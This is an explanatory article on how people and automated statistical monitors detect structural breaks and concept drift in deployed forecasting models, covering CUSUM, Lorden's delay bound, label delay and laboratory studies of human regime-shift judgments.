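# Humans and automated monitors at detecting structural breaks in deployed models

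## What a structural break is and what it means to notice one

A structural break is a lasting change in the process that generates a body of data, after which relationships learned from the older data no longer hold. Economists often call it a regime change. Breaks matter to anyone who relies on a predictive model, because the model keeps applying the patterns in its training data whether or not they still hold. Either a person has to notice the break, or an automated monitor has to raise an alarm. An automated monitor is software that checks a model's inputs, outputs or errors for departures from a baseline.

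In early 2020, a British shop selling groceries and clothes might have used a model to forecast each day's sales from past sales, prices, the day of the week and the time of year. On 23 March the government announced a lockdown, and many non-essential shops closed. If left unchanged, the model would have kept forecasting normal spring sales. In its March retail bulletin, the Office for National Statistics reported that clothing shops' sales volume fell 34.8% from February. Food shops' sales volume rose 10.4%, the strongest growth on record, with a 31.4% rise at alcohol shops within that group. The bulletin's "March" covered five weeks, only two of them under social distancing, so the monthly figures understate how abrupt the change was.

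The clothing figures are easy to interpret in hindsight. Clothing sales in supermarkets fell 28.4% in March 2020 but had risen 3.3% in March 2019, so the time of year does not explain the drop. The decline continued in April, when clothing shops' sales fell a further 50.2%, according to the Office for National Statistics. But the March figures were not published until 24 April, a month after the lockdown began.

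Someone watching daily sales would have seen movement much sooner, but would have had trouble interpreting it. O'Connell, de Paula and Smith (2020), in *Preparing for a pandemic*, used barcode scans from 17,000 households to follow spending day by day. Spending on staples such as pasta and tinned food peaked on 14 March, nine days before the lockdown, at more than 80% above its January–February average. Spending on household supplies such as soap and toilet tissue peaked the same day, at more than 70% above its average. Spending on staples then fell but settled above its 2019 level, while spending on household supplies returned to roughly its 2019 level. Someone looking at the two curves on 14 March could not have told which increase would partly last.

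### Breaks, shifts, drifts and their lookalikes

A model uses inputs X to predict an outcome Y. P(X) describes how common each kind of input is, and P(Y|X) describes how likely each outcome is given the input. Covariate shift is a change in P(X) while P(Y|X) stays the same, and concept drift is a change in P(Y|X), whether sudden or gradual. A structural break is concept drift that lasts, and the term usually implies that the change was abrupt. *Robust forecast methods and monitoring during structural change* (Eklund, Kapetanios and Price, 2013), for example, defines structural change as irregular, discrete and permanent. Some writers also use "concept drift" for changes in P(X), but the narrower sense is more useful for monitoring because a tool that catches one kind of change may miss the other.

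Several other events can produce the same jolt on a sales chart.

| Event | What happens | Example in a shop |
|---|---|---|
| Structural break | The relation between inputs and sales changes and stays changed | A lockdown shuts the clothing floor for months, and discounts stop bringing in buyers |
| Covariate shift | The mix of inputs changes but the relation holds | A student residence opens nearby, and the newcomers buy what students always bought |
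| Gradual concept drift | The relation changes by degrees | The same discount sells fewer coats each year as shoppers move online |
| Outlier | A few odd observations, then normal service | A caterer buys 400 packets of pasta one Tuesday |
| Seasonal swing | A large change that returns on schedule | Chocolate sales climb before Easter |
| Data-pipeline fault | The record changes while the customers do not | A broken link to the tills enters zero for bread that is selling well |

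An outlier becomes apparent within days, and a seasonal swing shows up in last year's records. Data-pipeline faults are harder to distinguish from a real change because they can produce the same numbers. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) describes a music streaming service whose model predicts which subscribers will leave. If users listen less, their recorded activity falls and more of them cancel. If mismatched identifiers stop the software from linking some users to their listening records, it fills in zeros. Recorded activity then falls in the same way, but users are no more likely to cancel.

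Mistaking a real change in users' behaviour for a failed link, or the reverse, can make estimates of a model's performance much less accurate. The team simulated both and tried to estimate the model's current F1 score, a measure from 0 to 1 that combines how many true cases a classifier catches with how many of its positive calls are right. A method that assumes users have changed was off by 0.01 when they had, but by 0.16 when the link had failed. Assuming that the score had not moved gave a smaller error in the failed-link case, 0.09. A method that assumes the link has failed was off by 0.05 when it had and by 0.41 when users had changed.

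### Detection, diagnosis and response

"Noticing a break" covers three separate tasks. Detection means establishing that something has changed. Diagnosis means working out what changed and whether the change will last. Response means then deciding whether to retrain the model on newer data, override it (change its output by hand before anyone uses it), or switch it off.

Anyone in the shop could detect the break on 14 March, because the shelves were emptying. Diagnosing it was harder, and the right response depended on the diagnosis. A model retrained on data from early March would have forecast a demand for soap that was gone by the time the lockdown started.

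Most monitors detect a break without explaining it. *Learning under Concept Drift* (2020), a review of the field, concluded that every detection method can identify when a drift occurred, but very few can identify how or where. People have begun using language models to help explain breaks. In the design of *LLM-Augmented Changepoint Detection* (2026), statistical methods first locate a break. A language model then receives the date, the size of the change and summary statistics for the 30 days on either side, and is prompted to suggest possible causes, including outside events near that date. The model is also instructed to flag speculation, and its answer is a hypothesis for someone to check.

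People can also respond before they know what is wrong. In April 2020, the University of Michigan's hospital paused a sepsis-warning model's alerts after nurses reported that there were too many. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) left open whether the alerts had become less accurate.

Some changes don't warrant a response. *Autonomous Concept Drift Threshold Determination* (2025) describes a case in which a new pattern appears for a single observation and then vanishes. A perfect detector detects both changes and triggers retraining each time. If the detector misses them, the model makes one bad prediction but will often have higher overall accuracy than if it had been retrained twice.

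### Why a better forecast does not show earlier detection

A model's accuracy with a monitor attached is an unreliable measure of how well the monitor detects change. Many researchers have rebuilt a classifier each time a detector signals a change, then credited the detector with any gain in accuracy. *Classifier concept drift detection and the illusion of progress* (Bifet, 2017) showed that a detector that detects nothing can also raise accuracy in this set-up. Rebuilding the classifier at fixed intervals beat every real detector in the test.

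Recent data is often useful simply because it is recent. In *The Window Dilemma*, Gower-Winter, Groen and Krempl (2026) tested a range of methods on a standard electricity-market dataset. A simple classifier paired with either of two well-known drift detectors was right about 82% of the time, while a rule that repeated the last outcome was right 84.8% of the time. They conclude that improved performance is "neither necessary nor sufficient evidence of successful drift detection".

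Eklund and colleagues compared an economic forecasting strategy that tests for breaks in real time with strategies that never look for one, such as averaging forecasts from models fitted to many different stretches of recent history. Testing for breaks brought only small improvements, and they preferred the methods that do without it. Those methods may be enough for a firm that cares only about its average forecast error. But an averaging method adapts without warning anyone, so it isn't enough for a firm that has to know when to stop trusting a model.

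The link between breaks and errors is itself loose, as Rossi (2021), in *Forecasting in the Presence of Instabilities*, shows with some short algebra. Suppose that the outcome follows

y(t+1) = β(t+1) · x(t) + ε(t+1)

where x is a predictor with mean zero, β is the strength of its effect and ε is independent noise. A forecaster who thinks y unpredictable forecasts zero every time. The expected squared error is then β² · Var(x) + Var(ε). Let β double from 1 to 2 while the variance of x falls from 4 to 1. The first term is 4 before and 4 after, so the average error does not move although the relation has changed. Hold β fixed and let the variance of x rise, and the errors grow with no change in the relation. Anyone who reads breaks off forecast errors, person or program, is exposed to both mistakes.

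Accuracy can even be higher when detection is worse. *How well does Classification Accuracy capture Concept Drift Detection Quality?* (Komorniczak, 2026) used artificial data with known drift dates and a dummy detector that raised alarms at random. Higher accuracy went with fewer missed drifts, but also with more false alarms.

### Who and what does the watching

The human watchers differ mainly in what they can see. Domain experts know the business or the disease. Tax, de Vries and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Learning for Fraud Detection in E-Commerce*, describe fraud investigators who search for new trends on their own initiative and write rules to catch them. Front-line users see the model's output next to the case in front of them. Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2021), in *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*, want clinicians to report predictions that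 conflict with their own judgment. Model engineers mostly see dashboards. According to Leest and colleagues, they follow measures of input change and data quality that correlate only weakly with losses in performance.

People may have outside information that a monitor usually lacks, meaning knowledge that bears on the forecast but is not in the data the model or monitor receives. For example, a shop manager who heard the announcement on 23 March could tell that the clothing forecast was wrong without seeing any sales figures.

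Some monitors, called error trackers, compare a model's recent mistakes with its earlier ones. They tend to ignore harmless changes in the inputs, a strength that *Interpretable Model Drift Detection* (2025) attributes to well-known examples such as DDM and ADWIN. But they need the true outcomes, so they can't count a mistake until after the label delay, the time between a prediction and the arrival of its outcome. A shop has its sales figures the same evening, while a lender may wait months to learn that a borrower has defaulted.

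Input-distribution tests avoid that wait by comparing only the inputs with a reference sample, but they can miss a change in P(Y|X) that barely moves P(X). This can happen when fraudsters learn to make their purchases look like everyone else's. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) treats this kind of drift as the most dangerous because input tests can miss it. Input tests also raise alarms for covariate shifts that don't harm the model.

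Language models that read text can now pick up some of the outside information that only humans could use before. In *Enhancing Regime Shift Detection Using Unstructured Data*, Yi, Mehra and colleagues (2026) gave a language model the minutes from consecutive meetings of the US Federal Reserve's rate-setting committee and asked whether policy had made a major turn.

### What a fair comparison needs

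A fair comparison of people and monitors must meet four conditions. Both sides get the same information. Both answer at the same moment, without seeing any later data. The experimenter knows when the break happened. The results include both the detection delay, which is the time from the break to the first alarm someone could act on, and the false alarm rate, which is how often an alarm goes off when nothing relevant has changed.

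The known date causes the most trouble, because real data seldom comes with one. Komorniczak notes that experiments on drift detection therefore rely almost entirely on artificial streams. These have exact dates, but they contain no news or customers, so an expert has no relevant knowledge to apply. Real episodes provide that context, but their dates are open to dispute. Suppose a monitor in the British shop had raised its alarm on 14 March. The alarm would be nine days early, or false, if the break is dated to the lockdown, but about two weeks late if it is dated to the end of February, when spending on staples began to climb. A gradual change may have no single date at all. Gower-Winter and colleagues give the example of an average that climbs in steps from 0 to 10, where a detector that compares the first half of the record with the second measures a gap of only about 5.

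Comparisons can also easily fail to give each method equal information and equal timing, as the Federal Reserve study shows. The language model's proposals, after a statistical check, scored 0.82 on the F1 measure, against 0.68 for the best detector using only market data. But the methods were scored against a list of 26 policy events, most of them announcements of the kind that the minutes discuss, and only the language model had the minutes. The statistical check on each proposed date used market data from the following 90 days, which nobody would have had at the time. A detection counted as correct if it fell within 90 days before or after an event, so one data-only method was credited for a signal 85 days before the announcement it supposedly detected. The study is good evidence that text helps locate past policy turns, but weak evidence about how quickly a method can detect them, and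 it included no human forecasters.

Standard statistical tests for breaks also rely on hindsight. They set aside the last stretch of data, typically 5% to 15% of the sample according to Eklund and colleagues, so they cannot detect a break that has only just happened. Such a test may date a past recession precisely but be useless for detecting a new one as it begins.

Giving a person and a program the same information removes the advantage people are most likely to have, which is access to outside information. An experiment that shows both the same chart measures which of them reads numbers better. Letting the person also read the newspaper is closer to working conditions, but if the person then does better, the newspaper may be the only reason.

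Even careful benchmarks can mislead in how they report delay and false alarms. The usual measure of average delay counts only the breaks a detector found, so a detector that catches the obvious ones and misses the rest looks fast. A monitor logs every alarm, but a manager who wrongly suspected a break has probably left no record, and without those cases nobody can calculate a human false alarm rate. That rate matters because a watcher can reduce delay by accepting more false alarms, and someone who declares a break every morning will never be more than a day late.

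## How fast any detector can be

A detector can catch a change sooner if it accepts more false alarms, and statisticians have worked out the best possible trade-off between the two. Their results cover any detector, human or automated, that works only from a stream of numbers. Observations arrive one at a time, and at some unknown date their probability distribution changes. After each observation, the detector must raise an alarm or wait, using only what has arrived so far. Statisticians call this problem sequential change detection, or quickest detection. It grew out of factory quality control in the 1920s and 1930s, and economists have since applied its rules to business cycles.

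### A running total of evidence

Factory inspectors began with Walter Shewhart's control charts, which raise an alarm when a single measurement falls outside fixed limits. Halme and Koivunen (2026) point out in *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection* that this method can be very slow to catch a small change because it ignores every measurement but the latest.

In 1954 the statistician E. S. Page proposed adding up the evidence over time. His rule is the cumulative sum, or CUSUM. Each new observation x gets a score, which compares how probable x is after the change, f₁(x), with how probable it is before, f₀(x):

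score = ln[ f₁(x) / f₀(x) ]

A positive score favours a change. The rule adds each score to a running total W, resets the total to zero whenever it would turn negative, and raises an alarm when the total passes a threshold b:

W(n) = max{ 0, W(n−1) + score(n) }

Suppose the British shop records how far each day's sales fall short of the model's forecast, in units of the shortfall's usual standard deviation. The shortfall normally averages zero, and the shop wants to catch a break that would raise the average to one standard deviation. If the errors follow a normal distribution, each day's score is x − ½, where x is that day's shortfall. Shortfalls of 0.2 and −0.6 on the first two days leave the total at zero. Shortfalls of 1.7, 0.9 and 1.3 on the next three days raise it to 1.2, 1.6 and 2.4.

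Before the break, the score averages −½ a day, so the total keeps dropping back to zero. After the break it averages +½ a day, and the total climbs. Without the reset at zero, a year with no break would leave the total far below zero, and the scores after a break would have to make up that deficit before they could set off an alarm.

### Lorden's bound

In 1971 Gary Lorden, a mathematician at Caltech, proved a limit on how fast any such rule can be. He measured false alarms by γ, the mean time to a false alarm when nothing changes. For the delay he took the worst case, meaning the least favourable date for the break and the least favourable run of data before it. Bartroff and Tartakovsky (2024), in *Beyond boundaries*, set out the result, which holds in the limit as false alarms become very rare:

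delay ≥ ln(γ) / I

Here I, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the information that each observation carries about the change. It equals the average score after the change. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) explains the bound intuitively. A detector needs ln(γ) units of evidence to keep false alarms that rare, and each observation supplies I units on average. The same paper applies the bound to detecting when a language model starts making things up. Each token (a word or part of one) carries about 3.5 units, so with one false alarm per 100 tokens, the fastest possible detector needs about 1.3 tokens.

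Lorden also proved that CUSUM reaches the bound. He considered a test that starts on a fixed day and has a probability of at most α of ever raising a false alarm. He showed that if a new copy of the test starts every day and monitoring stops as soon as any copy raises an alarm, the mean time to a false alarm is at least 1/α and the delay is no longer than that of a single copy. CUSUM amounts to running all the copies at once. In 1986 George Moustakides proved that, by Lorden's measure, no rule beats a correctly tuned CUSUM at any false alarm rate.

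For a shift of μ standard deviations in the mean of normally distributed data, I = μ²/2, so a shift of one standard deviation gives half a unit of information a day. If the shop accepts one false alarm per 1,000 days, the delay is about ln(1000)/0.5, or 14 days. For a shift of half a standard deviation, it is about ln(1000)/0.125, or 55 days.

These are first-order approximations, and at this false alarm rate they overstate the delays. The simple threshold b = ln(γ) guarantees an average of at least 1,000 days between false alarms and usually gives far more. With the threshold tuned to exactly 1,000 days, a finer approximation by David Siegmund gives delays of about 10 and 31 days. The way delay grows with ln(γ) is more dependable than the exact numbers. In Halme and Koivunen's simulations of a half-standard-deviation shift, the worst-case delay rose linearly with ln(γ), at the slope the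 bound predicts.

Under the formula, a monitor can greatly reduce false alarms with little added delay, but it takes a long time to detect small shifts. Cutting false alarms tenfold adds less than five days to the delay for a one-standard-deviation shift, while halving the size of the shift quadruples the delay. A shift of five standard deviations produces 12.5 units a day, nearly twice the amount needed to raise an alarm, so a monitor should catch it on the first day the data arrive.

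A person reading the same sales figures faces the same limit. Anyone who consistently detects breaks sooner than it allows, without raising more false alarms, must be using information from another source.

The bound is also too optimistic for most real monitors, because it assumes that the detector's designer knows what the data will look like after the break, and usually nobody does. A common remedy is to run CUSUM for many possible changes at once and raise an alarm when any of the totals gets high enough. According to Halme and Koivunen, having K unknown quantities raises the evidence required from ln(γ) to roughly ln(γ) + (K/2)·ln(ln γ). At one false alarm per 1,000 days, ten unknowns raise it from 6.9 units to about 16.6.

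### Late outcomes and many series

The calculation so far starts when the first post-break data arrive. An error tracker must also wait for labels, and a better detector can't shorten that wait. A label delay of 30 days turns the 14 days into 44 and the 55 into 85. Label delay is a particular problem in payment fraud, where a victim may take weeks to report a charge. *STUDD* (2021), a paper on detecting drift without labels, points out that some labels may never arrive.

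Firms also rarely monitor just one series. A shop chain might track 1,000 products, each with its own CUSUM set to one false alarm per 1,000 days. The chain would then get about one false alarm a day, and someone has to look into each one. To get one false alarm per 1,000 days overall, each CUSUM must be set to one per million days. Because ln(1,000,000) is twice ln(1,000), this doubles every detection delay.

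The table gives the first-order delays in days. The middle two columns assume one false alarm per 1,000 days on a single series, and the last assumes one per 1,000 days across all 1,000 series.

| Shift in the mean, in standard deviations | One series | One series, outcomes 30 days late | One of 1,000 series |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 33 | 7 |
| 1 | 14 | 44 | 28 |
| ½ | 55 | 85 | 111 |
| ¼ | 221 | 251 | 442 |

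Raising the thresholds makes false alarms rarer, but it doesn't make the first alarm trustworthy. In *Multiple testing in multi-stream sequential change detection*, Dandapanthula and Ramdas (2025) proved that any monitor with a finite mean time to false alarm has a worst-case false discovery rate (the expected share of reported changes that are false) of one. If nothing ever changes and a manager acts on the first alarm, every change reported at that point is false, however long the wait. Dandapanthula and Ramdas propose judging a monitor by its error rate divided by the expected length of monitoring. A manager who will tolerate a 10% false discovery rate and expects to monitor for 100 days would set the limit at 0.1/100, or 0.001 a day.

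Monitoring many series can also speed up detection if a break hits several of them at once. Ten independent series that each shift by half a standard deviation together provide 1.25 units of information a day. A monitor that pools exactly those ten would need under 6 days to detect the break, compared with 55 for each series alone. Positively correlated series provide less because their information partly overlaps.

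### Changes that leave the inputs alone

An input-distribution test cannot detect a change in P(Y|X) if the distribution of the inputs stays the same, however much data it uses. Its result depends only on the inputs, so an alarm is no more likely after the break than before it. In Lorden's formula, I is then zero and the delay has no upper limit.

Sanderink (2026), in *Per-Prediction Uncertainty Is Not a Regime Detector*, stated this limit as a theorem and tested it. The test used a second model that predicts, from the inputs, how wrong the first model will be on each case. Sanderink averaged these predictions over many cases to monitor the first model as a whole. On a set of 10,000 photographs, the average distinguished corrupted images from clean ones with an AUROC of 0.955. (AUROC is the probability that a monitor gives a bad case a higher alarm score than a good one, so 0.5 is chance.)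 When Sanderink changed the correct labels but left the photographs alone, the AUROC was exactly 0.500.

The same problem appeared in a model that ranked up to 100 US shares by expected return. Its rankings stopped working in 2021 and again in 2024, but market volatility did not indicate either failure. Averages of the predicted errors separated bad days from good ones with an AUROC of only about 0.55, while a CUSUM on the rankings' actual performance reached 0.796. The model forecast returns over 20 trading days, and Sanderink shortened the label delay by having the monitor score the rankings on partial returns before the 20 days were up. On the relevant breaks, this raised the alarm a median of 25 trading days earlier than a slow average of past performance.

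The theorem applies only if the joint distribution of the inputs stays the same. An input test can still detect a change in the correlations between inputs, even if each input keeps its own distribution. Many breaks also change both the inputs and their relation to the outcome. A lockdown, for example, changes who comes into a shop and how customers respond to a discount. *Time to Retrain?* (2024) describes label-free drift detection as assuming that the two change together.

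When the inputs do change, label-free monitors can be fast. In *Diagnostic Runtime Monitoring with Martingales*, Hindy, Luo and colleagues (2024) trained a neural network to guess which of two samples was newer. If nothing has shifted, the network can't do better than chance. Correct guesses raise a score, and the chance of a false alarm is provably at most 1%. When the team added noise to the camera images guiding a taxiing aircraft in a flight simulator, the monitor raised an alarm after about 15 samples on average, compared with 38 for an older method.

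Error trackers can miss breaks too, as Rossi's algebra showed, so the choice between tracking inputs and tracking errors depends on which breaks a firm fears most. People also miss breaks that don't show up in whatever they are watching. Even the most experienced engineer can't detect a change in P(Y|X) from a dashboard that displays only inputs.

### Broken legs and outside information

In his 1954 book *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, the psychologist Paul Meehl gave the classic argument for sometimes setting a formula aside. In his example, a formula gives a 90% probability that a certain professor will go to the cinema tonight, but someone then learns that the professor has just broken a leg. Any sensible person would now set the formula aside. Even a well-made formula misses this case, because broken legs are so rare that its data contain too few to learn from.

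A related branch of detection theory can quantify how useful such a fact is. In the 1960s Albert Shiryaev studied a rule that raises an alarm when the probability that a break has already happened passes a chosen level. The rule starts from a prior belief about how often breaks occur and updates it with each observation. Suppose the shop sets the level at 95% and expects a break on one day in 1,000. The odds must rise from 1:999 to 19:1, a factor of about 19,000, which requires nearly 10 units of evidence. At half a unit a day, collecting that much evidence takes roughly 20 days.

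If the manager hears a credible rumour that makes a break today as likely as not, the odds need to rise only 19-fold to reach 95%, which takes about 6 days. If a government announcement makes the break 99% certain, the probability is past 95% before the shop records any sales under the new conditions, so the delay is zero. The delay can even be negative, because a manager who knows that a rival will open next door in three weeks can flag the forecast three weeks early.

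None of this violates Lorden's bound, which applies only to rules that use the monitored data. The advantage comes from the news, so software that reads the same news in time could also gain it.

Meehl thought that true broken legs were rare. In a 1989 article in *Science*, he, Robyn Dawes and David Faust argued that clinicians who are free to depart from a formula find too many exceptions and make more wrong corrections than right ones. The professor's broken leg is an unusually good reason to depart from a formula because it is easy to check and almost certain to change the outcome. A manager's feeling that customers seem different this month is hard to check and may not mean the formula is wrong.

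Suppose a real break happens once every 1,000 days. A manager who spots every real break immediately, but also sees a false one every 50 days, will set the model aside wrongly 20 times for each time they do so correctly. That can still be worthwhile if a real break does enough harm and a false alarm does little. But the manager's false alarm rate is 20 times that of the shop's CUSUM, and their perfect record on real breaks would make this easy to overlook.

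### Breaks too small to chase

Many breaks are not worth finding if the only goal is forecasting. Suppose the shop forecasts each day's sales with a simple average of past days, and a break happened 10 days ago in its 100 days of records. Daily sales vary around their mean with a standard deviation of 10%. The average of all 100 days is stable, but 90 of those days came before the break, so it misses by nine-tenths of the shift on average. The average of the last 10 days has no such bias, but its variance is ten times as large. The shop forecasts better with the full record unless the shift exceeds about 3.3% of sales, a third of a standard deviation.

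A CUSUM would need about 124 days to detect a shift of that size. A manager who knows the date of the break from outside information could therefore act on it almost four months before a monitor could detect the break.

*Does modeling a structural break improve forecast accuracy?* (Boot and Pick, 2019) turns this trade-off into a formal test. It checks whether a model's parameters have changed enough for a forecast from post-break data to beat one from the full record, whereas standard tests check for any change at all. If the date of the break is known, the test statistic must exceed 7.00, compared with 3.84 in a conventional test. If the date is unknown, the threshold is higher still. Pick's plain-language summary, *Do structural breaks matter when forecasting?*, puts the smallest break worth accounting for at three standard deviations if it came early in the record, falling towards one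 if it came late. These standard deviations measure uncertainty in the estimated change in the forecast, not the day-to-day variation in the CUSUM example.

In a large collection of US economic series, Boot and Pick found that breaks that matter for forecasting were two to three times less common than a standard test suggested. Acting only on those breaks gave more accurate forecasts than acting on every break the standard test found.

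Eklund and colleagues preferred averaging forecasts to testing for breaks, based on their results for 94 British economic series. Their test was a CUSUM-type monitor. After an alarm, the forecaster waited for a few new observations and then gradually shifted weight from the old model to one fitted only to post-alarm data. Compared with ignoring breaks, this method cut the typical forecast error by 2% to 3% on average. Averaging, which Hashem Pesaran and Allan Timmermann had advocated, cut it by 8% to 10%.

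Averaging was riskier, though. On the worst British series it made errors 30% larger, while monitoring never made them more than 5% larger. On 97 US series, where breaks were much rarer, neither approach helped much, and from 1975 to 1986 averaging did about 3% worse than ignoring breaks. The team also put monitoring at a disadvantage by treating the date of the alarm as the date of the break, so the new model used none of the data from between the two. A forecaster who could date the break better might gain more from monitoring.

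Given these results and the delay figures, a faster detector is most worthwhile for shifts between about half and two standard deviations. A monitor takes most of a year to find a shift of a quarter of a standard deviation, and by then a forecast that relies on recent data will have adjusted to much of it. When the shift is several standard deviations, almost any method will raise an alarm within a day or two of the data arriving. Most of the delay is then the wait for outcomes, which outside information can remove.

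Fast detection also matters more when each day of delay does more damage than the last, as when trading losses compound or a fault spreads through a power grid. Vincent Poor showed in 1998 that the best rule in such cases is a CUSUM with a constant added to every day's score, so that the total rises towards the alarm threshold sooner.

But even a detector that is usually right can do more harm than good. Sanderink simulated a strategy that stopped trading whenever its share-ranking model had recently performed poorly. It sat out 47% of days, and 80% of those were bad days. Over the whole period, its Sharpe ratio, which measures return relative to risk, was 1.88, compared with 2.73 for the same strategy without the monitor. The monitor reduced the largest loss in a crisis only from 7.4% to 6.7%.

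## Laboratory experiments with people asked to detect change

Psychologists measure how close people come to the ideal detector by showing them a stream of simple signals and telling them how the signals are generated. They then compare people's judgments with those given by Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability when new evidence arrives.

Massey and Wu (2005) recount in *Detecting Regime Shifts* that researchers in the 1960s and 1970s found people reacting too slowly to change in some studies and too quickly in others, and that little research followed for about thirty years. Companies have made both mistakes. In the late 1980s Xerox moved significant resources into an X-ray method of making computer chips, expecting a shift in the industry that never came. A decade earlier the bicycle maker Schwinn had dismissed the mountain bike as a fad, and so lost its lead in the American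 market. Such examples can't show which mistake is more common, so Massey and Wu built a task in which they could calculate the right answer after every signal.

### Ten balls and one possible switch

A computer draws balls from one of two urns. The red urn holds mostly red balls, and the blue urn holds the same proportion of blue ones. Each trial starts with the red urn and runs for ten draws. Before every draw, including the first, the computer switches to the blue urn with a fixed probability q, and it never switches back. The subject sees each ball and then states the probability that the switch has happened. Both q and the contents of the urns stay on the screen throughout.

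The quality of the signal depends on how different the urns are. If they hold 60:40 and 40:60 mixtures, a blue ball is 1.5 times as likely to come from the blue urn as from the red one. This ratio, d, is 3 for 75:25 urns and 9 for 90:10 urns. Each ball drawn after a switch provides an average of about 0.08, 0.55 or 1.76 units of information, respectively, in the units of Lorden's bound. The value for the 75:25 urns is close to what the British shop gets each day from a shift of one standard deviation. With the 60:40 urns, ten balls drawn after a switch provide only about 0.8 units, so nobody could detect the change reliably.

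Bayes' rule gives the correct answer after each ball. The odds that the switch has happened start at zero, and each blue ball changes them as follows:

new odds = d × (old odds + q) / (1 − q)

After a red ball, the formula divides by d instead of multiplying. Suppose the first ball is blue. If q is 1% and d is 1.5, the odds become 1.5 × 0.01/0.99, or about 0.015, and the probability is about 1.5%. If q is 10% and d is 9, the odds become 9 × 0.1/0.9, or 1, and the probability is 50%. The probability after the same blue ball is therefore more than 30 times as high in the second case.

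People's answers differ much less. Wang, Wu and Wu (2025), in a paper also called *Detecting Regime Shifts*, gave the task to 30 people in a brain scanner and estimated how each person distorted the chance of a switch and the signal odds. On average, they treated a 1% chance of a switch as 3.7%, and a 10% chance as 6.5%. They treated signal odds of 1.5 as about 2.0, and odds of 9 as about 3.5. Putting these averages into Bayes' rule gives a rough idea of what a typical subject would answer after one blue ball.

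| Chance of a switch before each draw | Signal odds | Correct answer after one blue ball | Answer implied by people's distortions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.5 | 1.5% | 7% |
| 1% | 9 | 8% | 12% |
| 10% | 1.5 | 14% | 12% |
| 10% | 9 | 50% | 20% |

People are too quick to believe that a change has happened in the first case and much too slow in the last. In the middle two cases, one distortion largely offsets the other, so their answers are nearly right.

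### One habit, two opposite errors

Massey and Wu call this habit system neglect. People react mainly to the signal in front of them and give too little weight to how noisy the system's signals are and how often the system changes, which leads to both errors. Two blue balls at the start of a trial justify a probability of about 4% in the table's first case and 92% in its last. Someone who answered 60% both times would overreact in the first case, where the system is stable and its signals are noisy, and underreact in the last, where the system is unstable and its signals are clear.

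The idea comes from work on fixed situations by the psychologists Dale Griffin and Amos Tversky, who in 1992 distinguished the strength of evidence from its weight. Suppose a coin is biased 70:30, but nobody knows in which direction. The probability that it favours heads depends only on the difference between the number of heads and the number of tails. Four heads in five tosses give a difference of three and a probability of about 93%, while 32 heads in 60 tosses give a difference of four and a probability of about 97%. People tend to see the shorter run as stronger evidence of a bias towards heads.

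System neglect predicts only how people's reactions differ between settings. People could underreact in every setting and still show system neglect, provided they underreacted most where signals were clear and change was common. The hypothesis therefore can't predict whether a particular shop manager will overreact or underreact overall.

### Three versions of the experiment

Massey and Wu's first experiment used 40 people from the University of Chicago, who had typically taken three university courses in mathematics or statistics. Each completed 18 trials. The chance of a switch was 2%, 5%, 10% or 20%, the signal odds were 1.5, 3 or 9, and the combination changed from trial to trial. Subjects earned more the closer their stated probability was to the truth, and after each trial they learned whether and when the urn had switched.

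Participants' answers differed from those given by Bayes' rule by a mean of 17 percentage points and a median of 8. They earned an average of $11.62, compared with $14.23 for someone following the rule exactly. They underreacted to blue balls in 11 of the 12 combinations. In the most unstable setting with the clearest signals, a blue ball raised the median answer by 11.6 points rather than the correct 23.1. In the most stable setting with the noisiest signals, it raised the median answer by 2.2 points rather than 5.6.

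Those medians alone are weak evidence for system neglect, because the subjects' two responses are closer together than the correct responses in percentage points but further apart as a ratio. A better test was to fit a version of Bayes' rule that let subjects distort q and d differently at each level. The true chance of a switch varied tenfold, but subjects behaved as if it varied only about threefold, from 3.4% to 10%. They treated a sixfold range in signal odds as less than threefold. All nine comparisons between levels went in the predicted direction.

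Random error could produce a similar pattern, because almost any mistake is an underestimate when the correct answer is close to 100% and an overestimate when it is close to zero. For the second experiment, with 32 undergraduates, Massey and Wu chose sequences of six balls whose correct final answers were close to 40%, 50% or 60% in every setting. After three reds followed by three blues, the correct answer is 41% when a switch has a 5% chance and the signal odds are 1.5. It is also about 41% after a less suggestive run of red, red, blue, red, blue, red when the chance is 15% and the odds are 4.

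People gave higher probabilities of change when a striking sequence came from a stable, noisy system than when a dull one came from an unstable, clear system. Random error alone does not explain this, because it would have made them equally accurate in every setting. Of the 27 comparisons between settings, 23 went the predicted way, and 29 of the 32 subjects showed the pattern in most of their own comparisons.

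In the third experiment, fifty students predicted the colour of the next ball instead of stating probabilities, and earned nine cents for each correct guess. They were right 64% of the time, compared with 69% for Bayes' rule. They changed their predictions 42% more often than the rule did, so this time they overreacted overall. Massey and Wu suggest that people who state probabilities tend to stay close to their last answer, whereas a choice between two colours rules out small adjustments and makes it easy to react to noise.

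This experiment also comes closest to measuring when people raise an alarm. In every setting, a subject should switch to predicting blue once the probability that the blue urn is in use passes 50%. In the most stable and noisiest setting, the true probability of a switch averaged only 11% when subjects first predicted blue. In the most unstable setting with the clearest signals, it averaged 90%.

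System neglect produces many false alarms where change is rare and signals are poor, but only a short delay where change is common and obvious. In the stable, noisy setting, two blue balls at the start of a trial raise the probability of a change to about 11%, and it takes seven in a row to pass 50%. A detector that raised an alarm after any two consecutive blue balls would do so in 71% of ten-draw trials in which nothing had changed. In the unstable, clear setting, one blue ball at the start justifies predicting blue, and a second takes the probability past 90%, so waiting for the second ball adds little delay.

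### Forecasting demand

People show the same habit when they forecast numbers. Kremer, Moritz and Siemsen (2011), in *Demand Forecasting Behavior*, asked subjects to forecast demand for a product from its past sales. Random temporary shocks affected sales for one period, while random permanent shocks shifted the underlying level. The six treatments combined two sizes of temporary shock (n = 10 or 40) with three sizes of permanent shock (c = 0, 10 or 40). Permanent shocks moved the level continually instead of once, so the task resembles gradual drift more than a single break.

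The best forecast corrects the previous one by a fixed share, a, of its error:

new forecast = old forecast + a × (actual demand − old forecast)

a = 2 / (1 + √(1 + 4/W)), where W = c²/n²

If there are no permanent shocks, a is zero, and a good forecaster treats every error as noise and ignores it. If permanent shocks are large and temporary ones small (c = 40, n = 10), a is 0.94, and the forecast should move almost all the way to the latest figure. In the two treatments where permanent and temporary shocks are equal in size, a is 0.62, and in the treatment with c = 10 and n = 40, it is 0.22.

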